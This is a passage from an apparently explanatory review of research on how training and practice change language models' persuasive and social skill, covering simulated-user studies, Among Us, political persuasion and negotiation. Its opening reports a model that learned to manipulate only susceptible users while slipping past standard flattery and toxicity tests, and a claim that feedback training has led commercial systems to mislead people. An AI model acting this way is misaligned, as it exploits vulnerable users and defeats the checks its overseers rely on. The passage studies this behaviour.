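The model also learned which users to manipulate. When only 2% of users were susceptible, it identified them from what it knew about them and behaved properly with almost everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often did not detect the manipulation. Additional safety training and filtering of the training data helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

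This is closer to the everyday meaning of social skill than most of what the models did in the policy experiments, where personal information hardly made them more persuasive. Here the reward depended on treating users differently, and the model learned to do so. But the users were other language models, and the researchers had hints of gullibility written into the profiles of the susceptible ones, so real people would be harder to tell apart.

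Chandna and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the study with simulated users, state that training on user feedback has already led commercial systems to mislead people. They consider the evidence that training on paid annotators' ratings has this effect much weaker.

### Where does practice help most?

Practice has produced the largest measured gains in strategy against opponents who adapt. Models playing the crew in *Among Us* went from winning fewer than one game in five to winning more than half after practice, even against impostors trained to beat them. Gains in single conversations are smaller. Using a reward model to choose replies raised the Llama models' persuasive effect on political issues by about a third. Two sessions of coaching did not clearly make champion debaters more persuasive.

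This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The game players were small models that could hardly play at first, so they had a lot of room to improve. A leading model would start from a higher level, as the commercial models did in the political experiments, where the reward model added much less. Practice at a game also teaches its rules and tactics, while a model in a persuasion experiment already knows how to hold a conversation. The opponents in *Among Us* were programs. Cicero played against people, but no version without self-play took part in its league games, so its rank does not measure how much practice added.

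The evidence on single conversations is better because it comes from real listeners. The gain from the reward model is the most reliable figure because it comes from a large randomised experiment. Most gains were small, but acceptance of wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points. This result is less reliable because faults in the training setup left the model with little to learn except how to sound convincing.

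Researchers could get better evidence on negotiation without a new training method, because Yu and colleagues have released their code. They could have people bargain with the Qwen model from before and after its practice, without telling them which version they had. If the gain with people were closer to the 1.48 points with GPT-4o than to the 0.17 with Claude, practice on simulated partners would be an inexpensive way to make a model better at dealing with people.
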